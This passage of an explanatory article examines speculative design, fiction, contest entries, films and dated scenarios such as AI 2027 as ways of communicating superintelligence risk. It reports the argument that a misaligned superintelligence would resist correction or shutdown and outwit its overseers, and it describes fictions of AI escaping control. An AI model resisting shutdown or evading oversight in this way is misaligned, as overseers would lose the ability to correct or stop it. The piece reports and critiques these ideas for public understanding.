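# Speculative design and fiction as ways to communicate the risks of superintelligence

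## What speculative design and fiction about superintelligence are

Speculative design and fiction about superintelligence are invented works that show what very capable AI systems might do to the people who build and use them. They include magazine covers with future dates, short films, games, dated accounts of the near future and exercises in which officials act out a crisis. Campaign groups, forecasters, designers and film-makers produce them, mostly for people who do not read technical papers on AI safety, and sometimes for the officials and legislators who may have to regulate AI companies. Designers and film-makers first developed these methods in works about nuclear weapons, artificial hearts and ageing populations, which provide some of the best evidence on how the methods work.

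### The risk and the difficulty of showing it

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it can only play chess. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems.

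Some researchers expect superintelligence and misalignment together to lead to loss of control. They argue that developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing the systems' goals by hand, and cannot reliably tell which goals the training has produced. While a system is weaker than its overseers, they can hope to find and correct any mismatch between its goals and the intended ones. A superintelligent system would plan, persuade and write software better than they do. It would also have a reason to resist correction, whatever its goal, because it would not achieve that goal if it were shut down or made to pursue a different one. The argument does not assume that the system hates humans or is conscious. Other researchers reject the argument, either because they doubt that present methods lead to superintelligence or because they expect developers to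 catch and correct misalignment gradually as systems improve.

This leaves a campaigner with very little to show. Someone who warns of nuclear war has film of test explosions and the testimony of survivors. Superintelligence escaping human control has no precedent, so there is nothing to photograph, and it can seem far in the future. Psychologists use the term "psychological closeness" for how near a risk feels to a person's own life, and "psychological distance" for the opposite. A conditional argument about future software starts out psychologically distant.

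Expertise does not necessarily help people imagine the future. Ed Finn, who founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, gives two examples in *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The climate researcher Manjana Milkoreit studied policy experts in the United Nations climate negotiations and found that they had a very limited capacity to imagine possible climate futures. At best, they pictured success as a lower number for temperature or carbon. At a workshop for N Square, an initiative against nuclear weapons, specialists found it almost impossible to imagine a world without such weapons. Both groups had trouble imagining success, though, and disaster may well be easier to imagine. Finn complains that popular ideas about AI still consist largely of killer robots and godlike machines. If he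 is right, the public already has plenty of pictures of a machine apocalypse but lacks a believable account of how the AI products people use now could lead to one.

### Speculative design

Speculative design is the design of objects, images or services for an imagined future, to provoke debate rather than to sell anything. Its best-known theorists, Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby, developed the approach at the Royal College of Art in London. In *Speculative Everything*, Dunne and Raby (2013) propose using design to speculate about how things could be, rather than to solve problems, as most people expect it to. They call forecasting "a pointless activity" because predictions about technology have failed so often. Instead, they start with a what-if question and build a scenario, a connected account of one way events could unfold, with or without a probability attached.

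Dunne and Raby map the future as a set of widening cones, adapted from a diagram that the futurologist Stuart Candy showed at the college in 2009. The narrowest cone holds probable futures, which are likely to happen unless there is a war or a financial crash, and most designers work there. A wider cone holds plausible futures, which Royal Dutch Shell and other companies began to explore in the 1970s so that they could survive whichever one came about. The widest cone holds possible futures, and Dunne and Raby place their own work there. They require a scenario to be scientifically possible and to follow from the present through a believable series of events, even if the designer has invented all of them. They leave fantasy, which falls outside the cones, to fairy tales and space opera.

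Designers can place a scenario in the cone of possible futures without claiming anything about how likely it is. A scenario forecast is a scenario that forecasters also present as close to what they expect. AI 2027, an account, with dates, of how superintelligence arrives, is an example. This is a much stronger claim than Dunne and Raby ever make for their work.

A series of soft toys in the shape of nuclear explosions, which Dunne and Raby made with the designer Michael Anastassiades, is a small example of the method. MoMA catalogues one of them as *Priscila Huggable Atomic Mushroom*, a 2004 prototype in reflective fabric and polyester stuffing, about 30 centimetres in each direction. The designers intend the toys for people afraid of nuclear annihilation, who start with a small one and move up through the sizes, much as a therapist gradually exposes a phobic patient to what they fear. Each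 toy corresponds to a real test; Priscilla was a 37-kiloton explosion in Nevada in 1957. In a later chapter of their book, Dunne and Raby explain that they gave the toys the materials and finish of any good product so that viewers would begin to wonder how serious they are. The toy slumps a little and looks pathetic, and then the viewer remembers what it represents.

Dunne told Design Week's *Profile* that he and Raby deliberately design their fictional objects "to look realistic and mundane". They argue in *Critical Design FAQ* that people dismiss an object as art if it is too weird and absorb it without noticing if it is too normal. They also want viewers to decide for themselves whether the object is serious or even real, and they rarely design scenarios of how the world should be because they find such scenarios didactic.

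Campaigners who use speculative design to warn about superintelligence can keep its plainness, but its open-endedness is harder to keep because they want the audience to reach a particular conclusion. Dunne and Raby leave some room for this. They accept cautionary tales, which are dark designs that draw attention to a frightening possibility, as long as they also offer some alternative to how things are.

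### Design fiction

Design fiction is a form of speculative design that presents an invented object as if it were in ordinary use in an imagined future. *Generative AI and News Consumption* (Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to *Shaping Things*, a 2005 book by the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023), Sterling wanted to combine science fiction with industrial design because neither could "imagine effectively" alone.

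The designer Julian Bleecker developed the idea at greater length. He started from a draft paper by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who argued that science fiction shapes technology as well as anticipating it, and he wanted to know how a designer could do the same on purpose. In *Design Fiction* (2009), the Near Future Laboratory post that introduced his essay on the subject, he described design fiction as "making things that tell stories". The designer makes the thing first, and the audience works out the surrounding world from it.

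*TBD Catalog*, from Bleecker's studio, is a mail-order catalogue from the near future, with 166 products and 62 classified notices and advertisements. It sells luxury ice cubes at a premium, from which readers can infer that water is scarce. In Near Future Laboratory's *Why Silicon Valley Hates TBD Catalog*, Bleecker complains that other imagined futures are either perfect or apocalyptic. The catalogue's future is in between, with dead batteries, bad firmware and hopeless customer-service lines. He also claims that design fictions are "more than entertainment", because a designer can use them to test a hunch before paying for a working product.

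Campaigners often use a format similar to the catalogue, the fictional media artefact, which is an invented magazine cover, newspaper, broadcast, memo or advertisement dated in the future. A well-known example is a fake *New York Times* produced by the activist duo the Yes Men, dated 4 July 2009 and headlined "Iraq War Ends". They and their helpers handed out about 80,000 copies in several American cities. Dunne and Raby find most of the Yes Men's hoaxes too sensational, but admire this one for its restraint and for showing readers a better world instead of attacking the existing one, as a protest leaflet would. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has since invited creative work about worse futures in its Superintelligence Imagined contest.

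### The diegetic prototype

Film scholars call the world inside a story its diegesis. A diegetic prototype is a technology shown working inside a fictional world, so that an audience can judge it as if it existed. Kirby (2010) introduced the term in *The Future Is Now*, a study of how scientists and film-makers use popular cinema to win support for technologies that do not exist yet.

Kirby opens with *Threshold*, a film shown in September 1981. In it, a surgeon implants a permanent artificial heart in a 20-year-old woman, and she walks out of the hospital without complications. Surgeons in Utah first performed this operation on a living patient in December 1982. The film credits 11 medical doctors as consultants, including Robert Jarvik, who invented the heart used in Utah and modelled the film's prop on it. Kirby identifies three public worries that the script addresses. Early on, a patient's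 body rejects a donor heart, which shows the audience why anyone would want a mechanical one. The doctors assure the woman that she will be the same person afterwards. Then the surgeon switches the device on, it whirrs, and a close-up shows blood flowing through it.

Kirby argues that a prototype on screen has an advantage over a real one because the film-makers control everything about it. They can include scenes that make the technology look necessary and leave out any that make it look risky. The whirring heart therefore showed the audience what Jarvik hoped for, but it was not evidence that the device would work in a patient. Similarly, a fictional superintelligence outwits its programmers because somebody wrote the scene that way, so its success is not evidence that a real one would do the same.

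Kirby's prototypes are also meant to create desire, whereas most fiction about superintelligence is meant to create caution. His earlier work is a closer model for such fiction. It covers films in which science consultants helped to stage believable disasters so that audiences would "virtually witness" them and demand action to prevent real ones. But a frightening film can also promote the technology it depicts. *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film in which a man uses virtual reality to try to take over the world's computers, angered many supporters of virtual reality, yet Kirby counts it among the films whose prototypes led directly to funding.

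### Between entertainment and the report

*The Terminator*, James Cameron's 1984 film about machines that hunt the survivors of a nuclear war, depicts an AI system beyond human control. Its makers had to tell an exciting story, but they didn't have to explain how such a system would come about. People who make speculative work about superintelligence also intend it to inform a debate, and they claim that something like it could happen. Finn used to mention films like Cameron's to give a crowd a shared reference before the "real" discussion began. In Issues in Science and Technology, he now asks for stories that are themselves part of the discussion, "research-based, technically plausible, hopeful". Warnings about superintelligence aim to be well researched and plausible but mostly offer little hope. Finn would probably object to this, since he lists apocalyptic language about existential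 threats among the things that keep people from seeing what AI is already doing.

A viewer cannot check the claim to plausibility from the work alone. Kirby contrasts diegetic prototypes with films such as *The Core* (2003), about a manned journey to the centre of the Earth, in which film-makers and consultants made something they knew to be impossible look plausible. The craft is much the same in both cases, but the makers of a diegetic prototype believe that the thing they show can exist.

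Fiction differs from a non-fiction report mainly in how much the writer has to commit to. A report writer can give a range, state the evidence for it and admit that nobody knows the rest, but a storyteller has to decide who owns the system, what it costs, who maintains it and what happens when somebody tries to unplug it. Finn calls this "speculative specificity" and thinks it forces writers and readers to follow consequences further than they otherwise would. At least one case supports this, though it involves only one expert and one story. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, responding to a story by Paolo Bacigalupi, wrote that it had revealed a connection in robotics law that had never occurred to him.

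The drawback of a story is that it presents invented details as confidently as researched ones. Readers may also be less inclined to argue with it. Psychologists call absorption in a story narrative transportation, and think it reduces counter-arguing. A tabletop exercise is a structured role-play in which participants make decisions as governments, companies or other actors. The players supply part of the story themselves, within limits that the organisers set.

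### From research to policy

Makers of speculative design and fiction about superintelligence turn claims from the research literature into invented works. They want audiences to bring the subject into public debate, and that debate to eventually change policy. Any of these steps can fail. A maker may misread the research, viewers may take away something that nobody intended, and politicians may act for reasons of their own.

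The British government tried out much of this chain on population ageing, a subject far from superintelligence. Voss, Revell and Pickard (2015), in *Speculative Design and the Future of an Ageing Population*, describe three workshops for the Government Office for Science, which they believe were the first active use of speculative design in UK policy-making. They reviewed the literature on work, services and transport and used it to build six digital images of the year 2040, which placed self-driving cars, exoskeletons and a robot repair shop among local details such as Manchester's canals. The organisers told participants that the images were not predictions. They then used coloured cards to move the discussion from likes and dislikes to the changes people would make in their own lives and those they wanted from policymakers. The team passed the material on to the policy process.

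Participants also noticed things the designers had not intended. The designers had left out human figures to avoid stereotypes, and all the groups complained that the scenes looked empty, unfriendly and perhaps under some sinister control. The transport images showed no rain, which is hard to render, and participants discussed what its absence meant for the climate of northern England. People looking at a magazine cover about superintelligence could likewise read unintended meaning into the year on the masthead or the face on the robot.

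Voss and colleagues judged the workshops a success because the discussion was rich and the feedback good. This suggests that the workshops engaged participants, but it doesn't show whether they influenced policy. The paper also describes an earlier American project, *Hawaii 2050*, for which the state legislature commissioned Candy and his colleague Jake Dunagan in 2006 to stage four possible futures for about 600 people. One was a citizenship ceremony for climate refugees. Afterwards, 92% of attendees agreed that the experience was thought-provoking and motivated them to act. However, the question combined two claims, and feeling motivated is not evidence that attendees later acted.

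In Amsterdam, Alfrink and colleagues made a video of a camera car whose automated decisions citizens could dispute. They showed it to officials rather than the public, using it as a prompt in interviews with 17 civil servants who worked with AI. They judged its success by whether these people were willing and able to engage with it thoughtfully. Dunne and Raby are not sure that anyone should measure this sort of work. Either position is reasonable for designers who want a good discussion. A campaigner who shows the same civil servants a film about loss of control wants them to believe in a danger and act on it, so judging whether the film worked requires evidence about beliefs, votes and laws.

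## Magazine covers, films and games that depict superintelligence

For its 2024 contest *Superintelligence Imagined*, the Future of Life Institute asked for works that would help an audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" The institute accepted any medium that could go online, from infographics to video games, and hoped to reach people who had never come across the idea. In a launch notice in FAD Magazine, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, described art as a powerful tool for this kind of education.

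### What the judges looked for

Nine judges scored the entries on three criteria. The organisers gave most weight to how effectively a work conveyed the risks to its maker's chosen audience. The second criterion was scientific accuracy and plausibility. The third was accessibility and portability, meaning how widely a work could spread without losing its effect. The organisers defend the accuracy criterion by arguing that an unrealistic work is unlikely to make people take the issue seriously. This argument is weaker than it may look, because it gives entrants no motive to correct mistakes that the audience won't notice.

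The question also assumes that the threat is real. The Future of Life Institute's reading list did include three texts that dispute the risk, among them *Don't Fear the Terminator* by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The institute recommended them in case entrants had a sceptical audience and wanted to answer its objections.

The contest received more than 180 entries between May and August 2024. The Future of Life Institute announced a $50,000 prize fund at the launch, then raised it to $70,000 to add a $20,000 grand prize for a short film, *Writing Doom*, to the five $10,000 prizes. Seven more entries received honourable mentions without money. The judges' biographies mostly describe careers in communications, ethics and compliance. Justin Liang, for example, was head of compliance for Google's hardware division, and Emily Schwartz had led media strategy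 for the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. Such a panel is better placed to judge whether a work will hold an audience than whether the failure it depicts could happen in a real AI system.

Six of the 13 works the judges honoured are explanatory videos, in which a narrator or an interviewed expert sets out the argument directly. The others include a set of magazine covers, two short stories, a graphic novel and a management game.

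### Effct's six covers

Effct, a team of six people in the United States, won one of the $10,000 prizes for *6 Magazine Covers from the Future: Warnings About the Dangers of Artificial (Super)intelligence*. The entry is a series of posters, with a website, that depicts the rise of superintelligence and the threats it poses to human existence. Effct chose the form because magazine covers "capture critical moments in history". The team placed a written description and a list of works cited beside each cover. Effct names policymakers, technologists and the public as its audiences, and says it wants to inspire action and a worldwide conversation about aligning superintelligence with human values.

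The judges liked the covers' simplicity. Eddy Altmann, who works for a non-profit that runs creative awards, thought they showed how complex the issues were without overloading the viewer. Schwartz also liked their touch of nostalgia and could imagine people translating them, displaying them at large scale or posting them on social media.

People who share one of these covers on social media, however, will usually share the picture alone, without the description and the works cited, which contain most of the explanation. The contest's portability criterion therefore favours the least informative part of Effct's work. Of the three audiences, a passer-by may need only the picture, but an engineer will want to know how the system got out of control, and a policymaker will want to know what to do about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Illustrating Superintelligence* (2024), the newsletter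 that announced the winners, describes the general public as the primary audience for all the submissions.

### How a cover implies a world

Magazine editors write headlines for people who have lived through the past few weeks, so they leave out what everybody already knows. A designer who imitates a magazine from the future does the same, so the viewer has to work out what everybody in that future knows.

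The following cover is invented as an illustration and is not one of Effct's. It is for the June 2034 issue of *Public Finance Monthly* and shows a woman in her sixties at a desk covered in paper. The headline is "The Last Auditor", with the subheading "One ministry still checks the system's sums. Why?" A smaller line in the corner advertises advice on what to do with an accountancy degree.

A viewer can infer a lot from this cover. It doesn't need to name the system, presumably because every ministry uses the same one. The word "still" implies that the other ministries used to check the system's work and stopped. The editors treat checking as an eccentricity, which suggests that the system has been right for years. A trade magazine for finance officials is still being published, so there has been no coup or war, and some people still have jobs. Together, these details describe a route to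 loss of control that involves no robots. If the system began to pursue its own goal, only one woman, who is close to retirement, would be in a position to notice.

But nothing on the cover explains why the system would pursue a goal of its own, which is the half of the argument about misalignment and the half that sceptics dispute. Without that explanation, a viewer could read the cover as a joke about bureaucracy, or even as good news about public accounts. If the designer added a second headline, such as "2031 Surplus Never Existed", the viewer would suspect fraud or a software bug before suspecting a machine with the wrong goals. The mechanism needs to be explained in prose, which is presumably why Effct wrote descriptions.

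The masthead and date also affect how believable the rest of the cover is. The same headline would be less convincing on a supermarket tabloid. The designer has to print a year, even if it is the detail they know least about. A cover dated 2080 would feel remote from the viewer's own life, while one dated next year would commit the designer to a timeline that few researchers would defend.

The institute warns in its brief that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, but a magazine cover dated after extinction would not be believable, because a magazine needs people to write, print and buy it. A designer has to date the cover before extinction or leave some survivors.

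### A real cover and an invented newspaper

According to TheWrap's *Time Cover on AI Declaring 'End of Humanity' Slammed as Fake News*, a 2023 *TIME* cover carried the words "The End of Humanity", with the letters A and I glowing inside "humanity", and the subtitle "How Real is the Risk?" One Twitter user wrote "Tech doomers at it again". Another called the cover inaccurate and dangerous, and thought the magazine could hardly claim to fight fake news after this. A third brought up the magazine's old cover about the Y2K computer bug. TheWrap judged that the cover was mainly meant to grab attention. The article quotes only a handful of posts, so it shows what kind of objection such a cover attracts but not how common the objection was.

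The *TIME* cover works almost the opposite way from Effct's. Its editors named the final outcome but gave no events leading up to it, so readers had nothing to piece together and could only accept or reject the alarm. Although the editors put a question on the cover, at least one reader took it as a false report. Designers of fictional covers are safer from that complaint because the future date shows that the cover isn't news. But a real cover has journalism behind it that readers can check and a publisher who has to answer for it, while a fictional cover has only what its designer chose to write.

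Bleecker's studio, Near Future Laboratory, has made an invented newspaper about AI that, like its catalogue, avoids alarm. *The Strategic Value of Design Fiction* presents the newspaper's AI as an ordinary part of daily life. Readers work out the social norms, shopping habits and laws of this future from the headlines and advertisements. The studio's *Psa Artifacts* collects related notices, including one about "Hallogorithmics", or "Hallos", which culture collectives use and which come from off-market and grey-market sources. A reader can infer that some AI products have become restricted or unfashionable enough to have an underground following.

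A newspaper has room for dozens of such items, so its makers can show several effects of a technology at once, including conflicting ones. This suits a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another and each step seems sensible. It suits a sudden catastrophe much less well, because news of the catastrophe would leave no room for the small advertisements. The studio also makes large claims for the newspaper as a business tool, expecting it to reveal blind spots in a company's strategy and help engineers, lawyers and managers understand one another. It advises presenters to describe how speculative artefacts have informed major decisions, but it doesn't name any such decision.

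### Argument as dialogue

*Writing Doom*, by the British film-maker Suzy Shepherd, is set in the writers' room of a television series. The team has to make a superintelligence the villain of the next season, and a newcomer with a PhD in machine learning helps them work out how and why it would behave like one. The judges liked how much the script covered. Sofia Pires, a communications strategist, singled out its explanation of how current tools such as ChatGPT could develop into superintelligence. She also liked its chess version of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI system that pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything else.

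Shepherd, like any human, is not intelligent enough to write a superintelligence's moves, but this setting lets her write people who try to imagine them and argue over the results. The characters can also raise objections when viewers are likely to think of them. Altmann thought the differences of opinion would let the audience connect with the film. Of the fictional works in the contest, this one can explain the most, because its characters can state each step of the argument and then defend it.

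Dialogue has long been weak as a form of argument because one person writes both sides. A sceptic in a writers' room gives in when the script requires it. Viewers who would have pressed the point further cannot, and may not realise that a better reply was available.

### An unexplained decision

The German writer Karl von Wendt took nearly the opposite approach in *The Great Plan*, a multimedia story that also won $10,000. A president announces the plan to an ecstatic crowd, but the people who have to carry it out begin to wonder what all the new data centres are for and why nobody may ask questions. Von Wendt never reveals what the plan is, and he describes the story as being about our inability to understand the decisions of a superintelligent AI.

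He withholds the plan, which puts the audience in the same position as the officials. If he had revealed it, readers would have seen a plan that a human novelist could think of, and they could have understood it and argued with it. Alexis Harrell, a judge who had studied narrative and data ethics, saw the intended point and wrote that people might follow a superintelligence because it promised good outcomes, without understanding its goals.

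Pires praised the story for covering risks including loss of control, surveillance, climate change, inequality and authoritarian regime change. But that list also shows how loosely the story is tied to AI. A secret plan, an adoring crowd and a ban on questions would fit a story about a human dictator just as well. Because von Wendt leaves out the reasons for the decision, a viewer cannot tell why a superintelligence would be harder to remove than a bad president.

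An honourable mention by Ramiro Castro, a British writer and animator, explains the reasons better. Castro's animated guide is built round a comic parable about a superintelligent AI called Messi, after the footballer. Elise Racine, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, wrote that it shows how such a system could, without any malice, pursue goals that conflict with human survival. Castro conveys this central claim about misalignment with an example that Racine calls exaggerated, and she wanted a few more examples alongside it.

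Other writers have used fiction to examine the politics around superintelligence. James Darnton won first prize in Youth4Disarmament's *Sci-Fi Futures Youth Challenge* with "The Oracle of Delphi Indiana". He combined the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, with the paranoid game theory of the Cold War to explore how superintelligence would change competition between states. A story can show two governments misjudging each other, which would be hard to do on a magazine cover.

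### A game whose rules make a claim

*Ctrl+Cmd* is a management game by Seven Sardines, a team of seven from the Philippines. The player runs a technology company and decides which AI projects to pursue, trying to reach a goal by the end of a term while balancing the AI's growing capabilities against its effects on society. One of the scores is for benefit to humanity.

A game designer has to specify exactly how much each project raises or lowers each score, while a film-maker can leave such effects vague. Together, these amounts form a theory of how AI development affects the world, whether or not the designers think of it as one. Players learn the theory by trying things and watching the scores change.

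Liang enjoyed the game and rated it highly for creativity, but he could not understand the theory. He found the link between some projects and the benefit scores ambiguous and sometimes faulty. Nearly all technological progress seemed to reduce the benefit to society, and he was "confused about the causal relationship between risks and harms". A player with the same confusion might conclude that all AI research does harm, a much cruder claim than the contest's own. Or they might decide that the scores are arbitrary and learn to work around them.

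The same explicitness made the fault easier to find, because Liang could choose a project, see the score fall and ask why. A viewer of *The Great Plan* has nothing comparable to test. But nobody knows the real values, and even specialists disagree about how much a given line of research adds to the danger. A more careful team would still have had to invent the numbers, and could at best have told players where they came from. Beatrice Erkers, who directs a programme on hopeful futures at the Foresight Institute, objected that the game takes time and puts off people who don't play games.

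### Later contests and campaigns

In an earlier worldbuilding competition, the Future of Life Institute invited 144 teams from 44 countries to describe desirable futures rather than warn of bad ones, because it thought media depictions of the future were overwhelmingly dystopian.

Its next contest after *Superintelligence Imagined* asked for both kinds of work. Keep The Future Human, which ran from September to December 2025 with more than $100,000 in prizes, took its name from an essay in which Aguirre argues that humanity should "close the gates" on human-level AI and superintelligence before it loses control. The suggested entries included animated explainers, a tycoon-style game about how society handles superintelligence, and a story told by someone in 2050 looking back on how humanity came to flourish. One of the possible special prizes was for the most compelling positive vision. This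 goes some way towards the hopeful stories Finn asks for, although the hope depends on accepting Aguirre's policy.

Entrants were now making campaign material for a particular proposal, rather than educational material about a risk as in 2024. Scientific accuracy was no longer a separate criterion. Instead, entrants had to show that they understood the essay, help its ideas reach more people and motivate action in the real world. Aguirre and his colleagues judged the entries, replacing the mostly external panel of 2024. They also scored how easily people could get hold of a work, including the entrant's plan for distributing it, and offered grants of $500 to promote winning pieces. No entry could take more than 20 minutes to watch or read, and entrants had to rate their own use of AI from 0 (not even a spellchecker) to 10.

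By 2026 funding had shifted towards regular video production. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that the institute had funded 30 projects since launching a digital media accelerator the year before, and that it had stated plans on its application form to spend $100,000 a month, more than the whole 2024 prize fund. Some of the resulting videos cover how to measure AI progress, or existing systems that behave unexpectedly, so not all are fiction or about disaster. The newspaper also raised the concern that a large amount of accessible content about AI disaster could inflame political debate.

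### Reach and cost

The 2024 judges often complained about length. Altmann struggled to stay engaged with an 80-minute animated guide, and Liang thought a 34-minute film by Troy Bradley could have been cut to 10 or 15 minutes without losing much. These complaints were reasonable, but long films on this subject have since found large audiences.

*Writing Doom* lasts 27 minutes and had about 507,000 views on YouTube by late 2025. 80,000 Hours (2025), a non-profit that gives career advice, made a film of the scenario forecast AI 2027 and expected it to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the film had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time. It cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour watched. About $50,000 of that was direct spending, and the rest was the value of about 450 hours of staff work.

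The team then made a second film about a real event, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. It cost slightly more and had 2.7 million views, at 39 cents an hour. 80,000 Hours thinks the first film succeeded partly because it told a story, which makes people want to know what happens next. Comparing the two films can't show whether this is right, because they also differed in subject and novelty, and the first had been out for three months longer. AI 2027 also seems to attract viewers whoever films it, as the BBC World Service had unusual success with it too, according to 80,000 Hours.

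Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare such videos by a common measure. They multiply the number of views by the length of the video and the share of it that people watch, which gives viewer-minutes. They then multiply the result by three weights:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

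Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a randomly chosen human and higher for people with more influence, with a suggested value of up to a billion for an audience consisting only of the American president. Qf measures how well the video conveys its message, relative to an average video by Robert Miles, an early YouTuber on AI safety. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants viewers to hear. Someone who would rather recruit researchers than pause AI might give a film about a pause 0.5. Dividing the total by the cost of the video gives a score per dollar.

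Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels get 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Mox, which was recruiting 20 video-makers for a paid fellowship, gives an average of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, not adjusted for quality. The table compares these with figures calculated from the costs and viewing times above.

| What the money pays for | Viewer-minutes per dollar | Basis |
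|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' film of AI 2027 | about 545 | Recorded watch time; cost includes staff |
| 80,000 Hours' film about Grok | about 154 | Same |
| *Writing Doom*, if it cost as much as its $20,000 prize | about 228 | Assumes that people watched a third of it |
| AI safety videos on average, according to Mox | about 120 | Not weighted |
| Good channels, according to Abramovitch and Chen | 150–300 | Weighted for audience and message |
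| Paid promotion of a YouTube video | about 8 | Excludes the cost of making the video |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | about 8 | Excludes the cost of making the advertisement |

The gap between the films and the advertisements is wide enough to remain even though the estimates contain a good deal of error. Abramovitch and Chen put the cost of the AI 2027 film at $126,000, a fifth less than 80,000 Hours did, mainly because the two estimates valued staff time differently. In the discussion beneath *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the forum version of their estimate, the maker of the channel The Inside View objected that they had understated the viewing time of his short videos by a factor of ten. With his own figures for viewing time and cost, his score rose from 18 to 389. The people who publish these numbers also have a stake in the results. Chen writes for Manifund, a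 funding platform that has paid for AI safety videos and was considering paying for more.

### What the view counts leave out

The average view of the AI 2027 film lasted about ten minutes, or 29% of its running time. 80,000 Hours credits some of the film's success to the emotional weight of its ending, which the average viewer did not reach. Of the ratings viewers gave it, 97.3% were likes. Some critical commenters called it speculative and alarmist, much as *TIME*'s critics had, and others thought it too credulous about what language models could do.

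None of this shows whether anybody understood the argument or changed their mind. In a comment on the cost estimates, Martin Percy pointed out that YouTube provides no data on either. He thought Abramovitch and Chen had measured cost per view and should have said so in their title. 80,000 Hours says it also lacks good data on who is watching and whether the film changes what they do, and it had not yet settled on a final measure of success. It guesses that an hour of viewing is worth somewhere between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. This hundredfold uncertainty is far greater than any of the differences in cost between the films.

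The number of actions viewers take is closer to what a campaigner wants than the number of views. In *Fighting to keep humanity in control*, a summary of its own work, the campaign group ControlAI claims more than 150 million views and 50,000 messages to lawmakers through its online tools. That is one message for every 3,000 views, if all the messages came from viewers. A video by the channel Siliconversations reportedly led to about 2,000 emails to representatives from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. The video spent nearly all its time asking people to write, whereas most films about superintelligence mainly explain the danger and leave the request to a link at the end.

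## Dated scenarios of how superintelligence could arrive

The writer of a dated scenario has to explain month by month how AI systems come to run the world, with each month following from the last. The designer of a magazine cover can simply show the result. The best-known dated scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit, published in April 2025 and which 80,000 Hours later filmed. The project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text in a livelier style.

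The four call the result their best guess and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". Anyone can therefore judge their work by comparing its dates with what happens, a test that speculative designers don't face.

### How the authors built the story

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), grew out of a workshop where people wrote short accounts of the future of AI. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he told the journalist Jasmine Sun that many participants invented a character and described a day in that person's life, whereas he wrote down events with dates. The AI Futures Project credits the scenario with foreseeing export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but admits that he also got many things wrong. Without a count of those errors, it is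 hard to tell how impressive the correct predictions are.

Kokotajlo spent about two months working half time on the 2021 scenario, while *AI 2027* took the equivalent of five people more than half a year. Its team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the whole process.

*AI 2027* bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One trend comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long a skilled human would need. According to METR, this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. A steady four-month doubling would multiply it by 64 in two years. If the doublings kept getting faster, as *AI 2027* supposes, AI systems might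 by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a human years, with 80% reliability. Coding becomes fully automatic in the story that month.

AI 2027 treats the trends as a much weaker guide after 2026, because from then on AI systems speed up AI research. Its authors had to estimate how much this would steepen the trends, as they explain in separate research supplements. During 2027 the fictional systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The authors think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so one year of the story could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

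When Kokotajlo and his co-authors reached the strangest parts of 2027 while writing *AI 2027*, they stopped and ran tabletop exercises to get ideas for what might come next. They count about 25 of these on the scenario's front page and "more than a dozen" in the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. In one exercise, players told their AI systems to build a reliable lie detector. This made a treaty possible, because American and Chinese leaders could question each other's officials every day about whether anyone was breaking it. But the president also used the machine to test his own people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo had not thought of any of this before the game. The team still chose which of the players' ideas to use. In the finished scenario, lie detectors for humans are only one of four ways to verify a treaty, and politicians, who want to be able to lie, dislike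 them.

More than 100 people, including congressional staff and think-tank researchers, commented on a draft in December 2024. The authors relied on such people for the politics, which they found much harder to forecast than computing power. In an early draft, SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, succeeded, but the real bill failed. The scenario has Vice President Vance win the 2028 election because nobody the authors asked knew who would win, so they "just picked the best guess". It presents this hunch as confidently as the computing figures, which came from models.

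Other groups use more formal procedures. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked independent experts to criticise its AI scenarios in structured sessions. It also sought informal feedback from existing projects, including *AI 2027*, so agreement between its scenarios and those in *AI 2027* would be weaker evidence than it might seem.

Lifland described the main difficulty of dated scenarios in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that people learn more from working out a specific case, even an unlikely one. A detailed scenario can be very unlikely even when each step is likely. If a story has 20 steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 1% chance (0.8^20).

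Kokotajlo accepts this, and told Sun that the probability of this exact scenario is "extremely small", though he expects broad similarities between it and real events. He would like other people to write scenarios too, so that readers see a tree of possible futures rather than a single path. The group offered $2,500 for any good alternative. About 15 people submitted scenarios, and he thought most were very poor.

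### From automated research to a leaked memo

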